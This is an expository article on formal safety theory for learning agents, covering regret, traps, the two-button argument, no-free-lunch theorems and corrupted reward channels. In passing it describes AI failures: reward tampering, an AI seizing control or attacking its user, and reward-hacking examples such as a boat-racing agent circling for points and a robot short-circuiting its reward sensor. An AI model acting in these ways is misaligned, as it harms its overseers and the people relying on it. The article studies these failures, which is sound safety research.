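# Traps, No-Free-Lunch Theorems and Formal Safety Guarantees for Learning Agents

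## Learning agents, guarantees and traps

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act in an unknown environment and learn from the rewards they receive. Many theorems in the field are guarantees that limit how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. Most of these guarantees assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A trap is a mistake from which it cannot recover, and no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid every trap in an environment about which nothing is known. Safety theorems for learning agents therefore assume that some knowledge about traps is already available, whether in the agent's initial beliefs, from an advisor or user, or through a restriction on what the environment can be like.

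### States, rewards and beliefs

At each time step, an agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes the agent's policy and the environment as functions. A policy takes the whole history and gives the probability of each next action. An environment takes the history and the latest action and gives the probability of each next observation and reward. If the agent controls a water pump, the action might be a motor setting, the observation a gauge reading, and the reward the amount of water pumped in the last minute.

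Whole histories are hard to work with, so much of the theory concerns a simpler kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a table of transition probabilities and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees which state it is in but typically has to learn the transition probabilities.

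To compare policies over an unlimited future, theorists weight later rewards less. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps ahead counts γⁿ as much as a reward now. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a state s as the best discounted total that any policy can expect from there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V(s, γ) = (1 − γ) · max over policies of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

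Because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the factor (1 − γ) scales V so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1. V is therefore a weighted average of the reward per step. The planning horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and 10,000 for γ = 0.9999, so long-term planning requires γ close to 1.

An agent that does not know its environment needs a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments it treats as possible. The prior gives each of these a probability before the agent observes anything. As the history grows, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward averaged over the prior. Because this average includes the benefit of learning something now and using it later, a Bayes-optimal policy does more than act on the most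 likely hypothesis.

### Regret

Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's expected reward. The best policy is the one that someone who knew the environment from the start would follow.

The usual illustration is the two-armed bandit, an environment with a single state and two actions, named after the slot machine. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, and the agent does not know which is which. Each pull of the worse arm reduces expected reward by 0.4 compared with the better arm. An agent that tosses a coin at every step therefore loses 0.2 per step on average, or 2,000 over 10,000 steps and 200,000 over a million.

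An agent that pulls each arm 100 times and then stays with the one that gave more reward incurs a regret of 40 in the trial phase. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the probability that the worse arm does at least as well as the better one in the trial is below 1 in 2,900. The expected loss from settling on the worse arm for the remaining 9,800 steps is therefore less than 1.4, and total regret is about 41. If the horizon is a hundred times longer, at a million steps, 200 trial pulls of each arm are enough, and total regret roughly doubles to about 80.

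Regret that grows more slowly than time ("sublinear" regret) is the formal sign that an agent has learned, provided it holds across a class of environments. If an agent keeps pulling the worse arm a fixed share of the time, its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps, so regret per step can go to zero only if that share does. A single environment is not enough to show learning, because an agent with a built-in rule to pull the left arm has zero regret whenever the left arm happens to be better. If the arms are swapped, the same agent's regret grows by 0.4 at every step. Leike and colleagues therefore call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm has a sublinear regret guarantee for it. Bandits are learnable in this sense even when the arms' average rewards may be arbitrarily close. The worst-case regret with K arms over T steps is then at least of the order √(KT), and some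 algorithms come close to this.

With discounting, the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces the number of steps. Kosoy defines regret as a difference between two scaled expected rewards, so it lies between 0 and 1, and an agent learns if its regret goes to 0 as γ goes to 1.

### Traps

A mistake in a bandit lowers the reward for only one step, but an action in an MDP also changes the state, and a bad state can last. For example, the pump discussed earlier might have three motor settings and earn a reward of 1 for each step it runs. The normal setting keeps it running. The high setting blows a fuse, which leaves the pump idle with reward 0 for ten steps before it runs again. The maximum setting cracks the casing, and the reward stays at 0 forever.

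Q(s, a, γ) is the value of taking action a in state s now and acting optimally from then on. For the running pump, the calculation is as follows.

| Setting chosen once | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | Limit as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High (ten idle steps) | 0.905 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Maximum (cracked casing) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

The blown fuse loses the agent about ten rewards however far ahead it plans, which is negligible over a long enough future. The cracked casing loses all future reward, so the loss grows with the horizon. Kosoy's definition of a trap separates these two cases. Let Q⁰(s, a) be the limit of Q(s, a, γ) as γ goes to 1. An action is a trap if its Q⁰ is below the highest Q⁰ available in that state. The high setting is a poor choice but not a trap. Kosoy calls an action Blackwell-optimal if it remains optimal for every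 γ close enough to 1, and while the pump is running, only the normal setting meets this condition.

The same paper also measures the worst repairable error by how fast the optimal value of a state changes with γ. For the pump this rate is 10, so the loss from a blown fuse is about 10 · (1 − γ).

A trap need not be a total loss. If the cracked pump could still deliver 0.8 per step, the maximum setting would have a Q⁰ of 0.8 and would still be a trap. The harm need not be certain either, since a setting that cracks the casing one time in a hundred has a Q⁰ of 0.99, which is also below 1. But the definition compares an action only with its alternatives, so if *every* setting carried that same risk at every step, none of them would be a trap and the unavoidable damage would add no regret.

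Whether an action counts as a trap therefore depends on where the uncertainty lies. Suppose a machine has two settings, one of which cracks the casing. If it is already fixed which setting does this, but the agent doesn't know, that setting is a trap. If a fair coin inside the machine decides which setting does this after the agent has chosen, both settings have the same expected value and neither is a trap, although the agent's prospects are just as bad.

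The distinction between traps and repairable mistakes is also sharp only as the agent's horizon goes to infinity. With a fixed horizon, it is a matter of degree. A breakdown that takes 1,000 steps to repair is not a trap, but at γ = 0.99 the value after it is about 0.01, practically the same as for the cracked casing.

Regret handles traps correctly because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step onward. Asymptotic optimality, another common standard, fails to do so because it only requires the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value to go to zero over time, with both values measured from the situation the agent's past actions have led to. Once the casing is cracked, every policy earns 0, so the gap is zero and the agent that cracked the pump qualifies as optimal. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of general learning agents, makes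 this point about any state with very low reward and no way out. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the standard disregards any finite number of steps, so an agent can meet it after being arbitrarily lazy for arbitrarily long. Regret continues to include the lost water, so once an agent has entered a trap, its regret grows in proportion to the horizon, whatever it does next.

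### Every environment, or the average one

A regret guarantee can be frequentist or Bayesian. A frequentist guarantee bounds the regret in every environment in the class, while a Bayesian guarantee bounds the average regret over the prior.

The difference matters most where there are traps. Suppose a pump earns 0.5 per step at the normal setting. In 99 of 100 pumps, the maximum setting is harmless and earns 1 per step, but in the remaining one it cracks the casing at once. The only way to tell the pumps apart is to try the maximum setting. With a prior that matches these odds and γ close to 1, choosing maximum has an expected value of about 0.99, while staying at normal has 0.5. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore chooses maximum on the first day. Its average regret is only 0.005, but its regret in the weak pump is 0.5, which is all that pump could have earned.

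A small enough average regret limits the worst case. Since regret is never negative, the regret under a hypothesis with prior probability w cannot exceed the average regret divided by w. For the weak pump this limit is 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, which is exactly its loss. Kosoy uses the version for N equally likely hypotheses, where the regret under each hypothesis is at most N times the average. So with a finite class, an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero does well in every environment that has positive probability. Average and worst-case guarantees can differ when the average regret cannot go to zero, as with the pumps. A Bayes-optimal policy still exists there, but being the best on average puts no useful limit on its regret in the weak pump.

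A claim that a system is safe seems to need a frequentist guarantee, mainly because a Bayes-optimal algorithm does well across an ensemble of possible universes and we live in only one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives this argument in its overview of a research programme that seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents for use in AI alignment. It also connects the frequentist guarantee to the definition of learning. Under its definition, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so learning which hypothesis is true means converging to the best behaviour for that hypothesis.

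An owner who held the same odds about the pumps might knowingly accept the bet, and it is not obvious that anyone would then have wronged him. But the agent acts on its own prior, and Bayes-optimality is only as good as the prior. Leike and colleagues cite an earlier result that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian agent follow an arbitrarily bad policy, as long as that policy yields some reward, because the agent never explores enough to lose its initial bias.

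A frequentist guarantee for "every environment" covers only the environments in the hypothesis class. A problem is realizable if the true environment is in the class, as Leike and colleagues, for example, assume. When this assumption fails, more data may not help. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 90% of the time, and gives them equal odds. If the coin is in fact fair and lands heads in 50 of 100 tosses, Bayes' rule gives odds of about three trillion to one for the 20% hypothesis, and the agent becomes all but certain of something false.

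In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) consider realizability implausible for any agent operating in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no hypothesis class that a computer can handle will contain a complete description of it. Unlimited computing power would not solve this problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers all computable environments. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the first one's hypothesis class. Aryal and colleagues instead use hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, and their agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance. Their implementation so far covers only stateless problems, such as bandits.

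### AI failures as traps

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, fear several failures that fit the definition of a trap. If an AI system attacks its user or seizes control from everyone, most of what people valued is out of reach whatever happens afterwards. Tampering with the reward channel is also a trap if the model counts the reward that the signal was meant to report, rather than the signal itself, which may stay at 1 forever after the tampering. By that measure the agent is trapped because its only source of information about its task no longer carries any.

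This translation is attractive because a theorem about regret can then also serve as a theorem about safety. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* explains the step with a deliberately crude example in which the objective is that nobody should die. An algorithm guaranteed to score highly on that objective is guaranteed not to kill many people. The theorem guarantees safety only to the extent that its objective matches the harm people want to prevent.

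Harmful self-modification is perhaps the most awkward case. One can model an event that destroys the agent or rewrites its program as a move into a state with no exit, and set that state's reward to the value of the world without the original agent. But an agent ordinarily learns what an action does by seeing the result, and after such an event the original agent no longer exists to learn from the result.

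## Why no agent can avoid every trap in an unknown environment

Suppose an agent faces two buttons, A and B. Its first press permanently fixes its reward, from that step on, at 1 per step if it presses the good button and 0 if it presses the bad one. The agent doesn't know which button is which, so its hypothesis class contains two environments, one in which A is the good button and one in which B is. The bad button is a trap, and no algorithm can be sure of avoiding it in both environments.

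### The calculation

Suppose the agent presses A with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The best policy for each environment presses the good button and has a value of 1. The agent's expected value is p if A is good, so its regret is 1 − p. Its regret is p if B is good. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

An agent that always presses A has no regret in one environment and loses all the reward in the other. If it presses A with probability p = 0.9, the regrets are 0.1 and 0.9. A coin toss gives 1/2 in both, which is the lowest possible worst case, although any single run ends with all of the reward or none of it. These regrets don't depend on the discount factor γ. The loss from the pump's blown fuse became negligible as γ approached 1, but here the worst-case regret stays at 1/2 or more however far ahead the agent plans. Without discounting, the coin-tossing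 agent loses an average of 5,000 in reward over 10,000 steps and 500,000 over a million.

The lowest achievable worst-case regret rises with the number of buttons. If only one of N buttons is good, the agent presses at least one button with probability 1/N or less, because the N probabilities sum to 1. In the environment where that button is the good one, regret is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.9 for ten buttons and 0.999 for a thousand.

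If the prior is even, every agent that presses a button has an average regret of exactly 1 − 1/N across the environments, so no way of choosing beats any other. Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems average over all problems in a similar way. With an uneven prior, some policies do better on average than others, but the best of them can still lose everything in a less likely environment, as with the weak pump.

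The problem arises because the error is permanent, not just because there are many options. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a long exposition of the theory of AIXI, also considers an agent with N possible outputs, only one of them right, that can try again after each error. If it tries them in turn, it makes at most N − 1 errors. With a thousand outputs, it errs on less than 0.1% of a million steps. The guarantee can still be useless in practice when N is very large, since trying every 40-bit code at one per second would take about 35,000 years. But that agent can still succeed eventually, which is impossible after a single press of the wrong button.

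### From Heaven and Hell to regret bounds

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, published the two-button argument as "Heaven&Hell" in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and again in Section 5.3.2 of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). He wanted to know whether guarantees for predicting sequences carry over to agents that act. A predictor's guesses do not change the sequence, so a wrong guess adds only one error. This is why a single universal predictor can predict almost as well as one that knows the source of the data. The two-button argument shows that no comparable guarantee holds for all environments once actions have lasting effects.

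Hutter responded by considering a weaker standard. It counts the wrong press as one wrong decision instead of the loss of all later reward, and it requires only that the share of wrong decisions goes to zero. He thought this was fairer because the agent had too little information to decide correctly. That seems right for judging the agent's competence, but it does little to reassure anyone affected by the mistake.

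Kosoy kept the stricter standard and put the argument in terms of regret and traps. The agent starts in a state with reward 1. One action keeps it there, while the other moves it to a second state with reward 0 and no exit. The mirrored environment swaps the two actions. Since the agent receives the first reward before its action takes effect, a wrong first action causes regret of γ instead of 1. Worst-case regret is therefore at least γ/2, which approaches 1/2 as γ goes to 1. An agent that avoids the trap on its first action knows from then on which action is safe, but it could learn this only by risking the trap.

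*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) presents the same structure as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It groups earlier theorems by the assumption they use to avoid the problem: every error is recoverable, the agent has enough prior knowledge, or the agent can get outside help.

### Time, computing power and intelligence

Until the first press, both environments produce the same history, so the agent behaves the same way in both. It may wait a thousand steps, simulate the panel or draw random numbers, but the probability p that its first press is A is the same in both environments. With p defined this way, the same calculation applies to any agent that eventually presses.

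Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Before the press, both hypotheses predict every observation equally well, so even a thousand observations do not change the odds. The first reward after the press shows which hypothesis is true, but by then it is too late to avoid a trap.

Unlimited computing power does not change this either. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that acting cautiously is non-trivial even for an agent with arbitrary computing power. AIXI, which has no computational limits, weights each environment by the length of the programs that produce it, so any preference it has between the two buttons comes from that prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* therefore concludes that no universal agent, including AIXI, can in general match the average reward of an agent that knows its environment, even in the long run.

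AIXI does have a weaker property called Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the two-button example, however, every agent that presses a button at once has this property, because any gain in one environment comes with an equal loss in the other. Hutter's summary of *Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes AIXI as behaving "optimally in any computable environment", but the example shows that "optimally" cannot mean "without regret".

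A more intelligent agent could make better use of the clues on a real panel, such as worn paint or a warning lamp, but only if it already had some idea of what they meant. Suppose a lamp lights above one of the buttons. If the lamp marks the good button in some environments of the class and the bad one in others, the agent has to choose between "lit" and "unlit" instead of between A and B, and the worst case is still at least 1/2. Having seen the lamp mark the good button on a thousand other panels helps only if the agent's prior favours the pattern continuing.

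### Refusing to choose

The agent could also press nothing. If doing nothing earns 0 forever, this gives a regret of 1 in both environments, which is worse than tossing a coin. If the agent has probability w of never pressing a button, its two regrets add up to 1 + w, so any chance of refusing raises the total. A doctor might face such a choice with two unlabelled vials, one an antidote and the other a poison, and a patient who will die if untreated.

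Inaction is a trap in the strict sense only if the agent can lose the chance to act. If the panel keeps working, waiting one step loses at most one step's reward, so no single step of waiting is a trap, even though waiting forever loses all the reward. If the panel switches off after 60 steps, not pressing on the 60th is a trap in both environments.

Now suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step for as long as it leaves the panel alone. An agent that never presses then has a regret of only 0.1 in each environment and never enters a trap. It is still not a no-regret agent, because the 0.1 does not shrink as γ approaches 1. Plaut and colleagues describe the general dilemma that an agent cannot neglect an unexplored action, because it might lead to paradise, but cannot risk it either, because it might lead to disaster. Many owners would happily give up the last tenth of the reward for safety. But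 the agent can choose this only if it already knows something about traps, namely that doing nothing is harmless.

### What the argument rules out

Suppose a hypothesis class contains two environments and, for every γ close enough to 1, any policy's regrets in the two add up to at least some fixed positive number c. One of the two regrets is then always at least c/2, so no algorithm is no-regret on that class. In the two-button example, c is 1. If the bad button still gave a reward of 0.8 per step, c would be 0.2 and the worst-case regret would be at least 0.1.

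Adding environments to an unlearnable class cannot make it learnable, because the worst case over a larger set is never better. The class of deterministic MDPs with two states and two actions includes both of Kosoy's environments, so it is not learnable. Neither is the class of all finite MDPs or the class of all computable environments.

A learnable class can still contain traps. If a red button is deadly in every environment of the class, the agent can simply never press it. A trap makes a class unlearnable when the agent cannot identify it before it is too late. Hutter also proved, as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* reports, that if any policy learns a class, in the sense of matching the informed agent's long-run average reward throughout the class, then a Bayesian agent with a prior over that class does too.

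The argument also does not imply disaster in any particular environment. An agent that always presses A is safe where A is good, whether its designer knew this or was lucky. The proof does not show how often real-world choices resemble the one between the two buttons.

### A harmless look

Suppose the agent has a third action, "look", which earns 0 for one step, shows which button is good and leaves the panel unchanged. The agent can then look once and press the good button, losing only the first step's reward.

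| Strategy | Regret if A is good | Regret if B is good | Worst case as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Never press (reward 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look, then press | 1 − γ | 1 − γ | 0 |

The traps are still there, but the pair of environments is now learnable, even if looking sometimes gives the wrong answer. If each look is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and the agent looks 25 times and follows the majority result, then by Hoeffding's inequality its chance of pressing the wrong button is below 1 in 2,900. At γ = 0.9999, the 25 lost rewards add about 0.0025 to regret, so total regret is below 0.003. The number of looks needs to grow only logarithmically with the planning horizon, so regret still goes to zero as the horizon grows.

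Looking helps only if the agent knows that looking is safe and that the display is accurate. If we add two more environments to the class, identical to the first two except that looking brings a reward of 0 forever, then looking in these is no better than pressing the wrong button. The agent's probabilities of pressing A first and of pressing B first add up to at most 1, so its worst-case regret is again at least 1/2. A display that points to the wrong button in some environments would be no more useful than the ambiguous lamp.

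Before an agent can rely on a test, it needs to know that the test is safe and what the result means. It might learn this from an earlier test, but it would need to know the same things about that one. Eventually it has to rely on something it knew before its first risky act.

Kosoy does not consider this a very strong requirement, at least for tasks that people can already do, since they have the necessary knowledge. The difficulty is getting that knowledge into the algorithm. It could be written as a formal specification, but human knowledge is often complex and partly intuitive, so Kosoy finds it more attractive to involve a person while the agent is learning. With delegation, for example, the agent watches what the advisor does in place of the look.

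## No-free-lunch theorems for prediction, rewards and preferences

Learners can need prior knowledge even when they face no traps. Since the 1990s, theorists have proved no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does well on every problem in some class without assumptions about which problems occur. The first theorems concern prediction and search, where mistakes do no lasting harm. Two later ones concern agents that have to learn what they should be trying to achieve.

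### Every learner errs equally often

Suppose an oven has a low, a medium and a high setting, and at each setting a loaf either burns (1) or does not (0). A learner sees the results at low and medium and has to predict the result at high. If every combination of results is possible, there are eight kinds of oven, from 000, which never burns bread, to 111, which always does. The table compares a learner that predicts the same result at high as at medium with one that predicts the opposite.

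| Seen at low and medium | Ovens still possible | "Same as medium" errs on | "Opposite of medium" errs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 001 | 000 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 110 | 111 |

The first learner seems sensible and the second perverse, but both are wrong on four of the eight ovens, as is every other learner. After any two results, two ovens remain possible. They differ only at the high setting, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. All 16 possible rules for turning the two results into a prediction therefore have an average error of 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

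David Wolpert proved the general version for supervised learning, in which a learner is given correctly labelled examples and must label new cases. An early form appeared in 1992, and the name "no free lunch" followed in the mid-1990s. The theorem states that, for any finite set of possible inputs, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside its training data when averaged over all ways of labelling the set. The restriction to inputs outside the training data matters because any algorithm can score well on old examples by memorising them. Wolpert (2021) explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that leaving those examples out separates memory from generalisation.

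The theorem also depends on how error is measured. It holds if every wrong label counts the same, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if the labels are 0, 1 and 2 and the error is the squared distance from the true label, always guessing 1 gives an average error of 2/3, while always guessing 0 gives 5/3.

When predictions are scored as right or wrong, all prediction rules have the same distribution of errors across the possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting on each of three mornings whether the porridge will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 rules for predicting from the previous days. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three others, and three errors in the remaining one.

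Standard methods also lose their apparent advantage. In cross-validation, a researcher sets some data aside, tests several learning algorithms on it and keeps the one that performs best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that performs worst, yet on a uniform average it does as well as cross-validation on new cases.

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready extended the result to optimisation, the search for an input with a high or low value. Suppose a search algorithm tries the oven's settings one by one until it finds one that burns bread. It succeeds on the first try in four of the eight ovens, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in the remaining one. These numbers are the same for every order of search, even if the algorithm chooses each setting based on earlier results. All algorithms that never try the same point twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible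 functions. An algorithm that moves towards better values therefore finds a good one no faster, on average, than an algorithm that moves towards worse values.

### What the uniform average assumes

The equality depends on giving every oven the same weight, including odd ones such as 010, which burns bread at medium but not at high. Under equal weights the three results are like separate coin tosses, so knowing one does not help predict another. In a larger problem, even if a thousand inputs have all had the label 1, the chance of a 1 on the next input is still 1/2 under the uniform distribution. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform distribution as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible, and under that assumption it is unsurprising that all learners are equally bad.

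It isn't clear what "uniform" should mean. One could assign probability 1/4 to each possible number of burning settings (zero, one, two or three) instead of giving every oven the same probability. The ovens 000 and 111 then have probability 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. If bread has burned at low and medium, the odds are three to one that it will also burn at high. The "same as medium" learner has an expected error of 1/3, and the opposite learner has 2/3. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has defended a prior of this kind. Wolpert rejects it, arguing that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it.

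Wolpert regards the uniform average in his theorems as a mathematical tool and denies that it expresses a belief that the world is uniform. Another version of the theorem averages over all possible priors instead of all labellings. In that version, if algorithm A does better than algorithm B under some priors, it does correspondingly worse under others. The fact that the real world is not uniform is therefore no reason by itself to prefer A to B, since the world might depart from uniformity in a way that favours B.

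Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over priors needs justification as much as averaging over labellings did. They also doubt that it makes sense to say the universe draws learning problems at random. But the two sides agree that any fixed rule for turning data into predictions must favour some problems over others. In Sterkenburg and Grünwald's version of this claim, which uses no average, every such rule does badly on some problem where another rule does well. This version is closer to the two-button argument, which also concerns the worst case.

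### Simplicity and models

The standard reply to the theorems is to favour simple hypotheses, a preference called Occam's razor. Its mathematical form uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints an object. A hypothesis of complexity K receives a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves its weight. With a suitable encoding of programs, the weights sum to at most 1.

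Suppose the learner always predicts the label favoured by at least half of the remaining weight. Each time it errs, the new observation refutes hypotheses holding at least half of that weight, so after M errors at most 2⁻ᴹ remains. The true hypothesis is never refuted and keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so M cannot be larger than K. A learner facing a rule that takes 100 bits to describe will make at most 100 errors, even over a billion predictions.

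The bound is useful only if the true labelling is fairly simple, and a uniform average gives such cases almost no weight. There are too few short programs to describe many long labellings, so fewer than one labelling in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the labelling itself. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter used this kind of reasoning to argue for a universal bias towards simplicity, and described an algorithm that does well on problems with enough structure to have a short description. The bias is still an assumption about which problems occur, although a much more plausible one than uniformity.

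Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that even this assumes more than most users of machine learning need. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user chooses for the task. A Bayesian method, for example, has no defined output without a prior. The method itself needs only a guarantee that it uses any given model well. Suppose a baker knows that if bread burns at one setting, it also burns at every hotter one. That leaves the ovens 000, 001, 011 and 111. The rule "same as medium" errs on one of these and "opposite of medium" errs on three, so the baker has a reason to prefer the first rule without any theory about the universe.

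The baker's model needs a justification too. Perhaps it comes from his experience with other ovens, but what he learned from them rested on further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this regress may not end. They think such a chain of assumptions is closer to how people actually justify their conclusions than a single principle about the uniformity of nature.

Guarantees for agents fit this view, since a regret bound is always relative to a hypothesis class. But a model is less useful to an agent than to a predictor. In prediction, any finite model that contains the truth is enough for a useful guarantee. If N hypotheses have equal weight, the same argument as before limits the learner to log₂ N errors, or about 20 for a million hypotheses. An agent can have no useful guarantee even when its model contains only two environments, one of them the true one.

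### Why simplicity does not remove traps

The two environments in the two-button example differ only in which button is good. A program that describes one can describe the other with a short added instruction to swap the buttons, so their complexities differ by at most a few bits. Suppose the environment where A is the good button is three bits simpler. The prior odds are then eight to one in its favour, and the agent presses A. If B is the good button, the agent has made one error, far fewer than the prediction bound allows, but has lost all its later reward.

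The programming language also affects which environment has the program that is three bits shorter, and the choice of language has nothing to do with the panel. A simplicity prior like AIXI's therefore cannot protect an agent from mirrored traps.

A preference for simpler hypotheses does help with traps that resemble earlier ones. Suppose a lamp has marked the good button on each of a thousand panels. The hypothesis that it always marks the good button is about ten bits shorter than the hypothesis that the next panel is an exception, because the latter must specify where the exception occurs. This gives odds of about a thousand to one in favour of trusting the lamp, which many owners would accept. But somebody first had to press the buttons on those thousand panels to establish the lamp's record, and there is no such record for a panel unlike any other.

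Even guarantees that require no assumptions about the data do not carry over to environments with traps. Given a fixed set of predictors, some methods keep their average error close to that of the best predictor on every possible sequence of outcomes. Wolpert calls such results "free lunches" and considers them consistent with his theorems, which compare algorithms only in isolation. These methods work by shifting towards whichever predictor has done best so far. An agent can do this with advice about the weather, but shifting to a better adviser does not help once it has followed bad advice about the two buttons.

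### Rewards that may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong, so that an agent can receive high reward while behaving badly. In one example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward.

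Everitt and colleagues model an MDP in which each state has two rewards, both between 0 and 1. The true reward measures what the designers want. The agent sees only the observed reward, which a corruption function computes from the true reward in a way that can differ from state to state. Regret is measured in true reward. They proved that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy can have a worst-case regret less than half that of the worst policy.

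The proof pairs each environment with a second one in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The two environments have different corruption functions, which make the observed rewards identical, so the agent behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so if it earns a total of G over t steps in the first, it earns t − G in the second.

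Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in the first environment and m the lowest. The highest possible total in the mirror image is then t − m, because the policy that does worst in one does best in the other. Adding the agent's two regrets gives

(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G)) = M − m.

The largest regret possible in the first environment is M − m, and one of the two regrets must be at least half of that. Choosing the environment with the greatest M − m gives the theorem.

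Suppose the robot can spend 100 steps either in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1 per step, or baking cakes, where it observes a reward of 0.2 per step. If the observed rewards are correct, the shower is worth 100 and baking 20. In the mirror image, the shower is worth 0 and baking 80.

| Policy | Regret if the signal is correct | Regret in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the shower | 0 | 80 |
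| Bake cakes | 80 | 0 |
| Toss a coin once | 40 | 40 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the two buttons, but the cause is different. With the buttons, the evidence comes too late. The robot never enters a trap, because it can always walk between the shower and the kitchen, but even a thousand visits to each room give it no evidence about which rewards are true.

Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising, because without any limit on corruption the observed reward has no connection with the true one. They use the theorem to argue that designers should specify how the two are related. They reject the tempting assumption that the observed reward is always within a small distance of the true reward, because all their examples violate it. The robot's shower, for instance, produces the maximum observed reward but little or no true reward.

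### Guarantees when corruption is limited

They themselves assume that the designers have made certain states safe from corruption, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment. It is communicating, so it has no traps, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. High rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2.

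Even so, a Bayesian agent can fail almost completely. Suppose there are 100 risky states, of which at most two are corrupt. After visiting all of them, the agent settles in the state that looks best given its prior and the observed rewards. But the class also contains an environment with the same observed rewards in which that state has the lowest true reward, 0.01, and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. Only those two states are corrupt, so the assumption holds. The agent cannot detect this, and it gets 0.99 less reward per step than it could, forever. This happens to an agent that maximises the observed reward. For almost every prior, it also happens to an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward and is not trying to exploit a faulty sensor.

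An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower disables the sensor, the agent cannot use observations from elsewhere to correct the sensor's reading there. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while in another. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

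Suppose at most q states are corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the agent can learn every true reward if each state is observable either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, the agent takes a majority vote. For example, if at most 10 states are corrupt and 21 give a report, at least 11 reports are correct. The agent collects all the reports in finite expected time and then faces an ordinary MDP with known rewards, for which no-regret algorithms exist. Everitt and colleagues show that the Bayesian agent that failed before also has sublinear regret in this setting, in line with Hutter's result that a Bayesian agent learns any class that some policy can learn.

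They think that stories about human life, or occasional careful evaluations by a person, could meet these conditions, since both can describe a state from far away. Watching what people do is less reliable, because an action mostly shows how the person values the states they can easily reach. The vote also protects only against errors that depend on where the agent is, such as a faulty sensor. If a supervisor misjudges the shower from every room in the house, the wrong value will win the vote.

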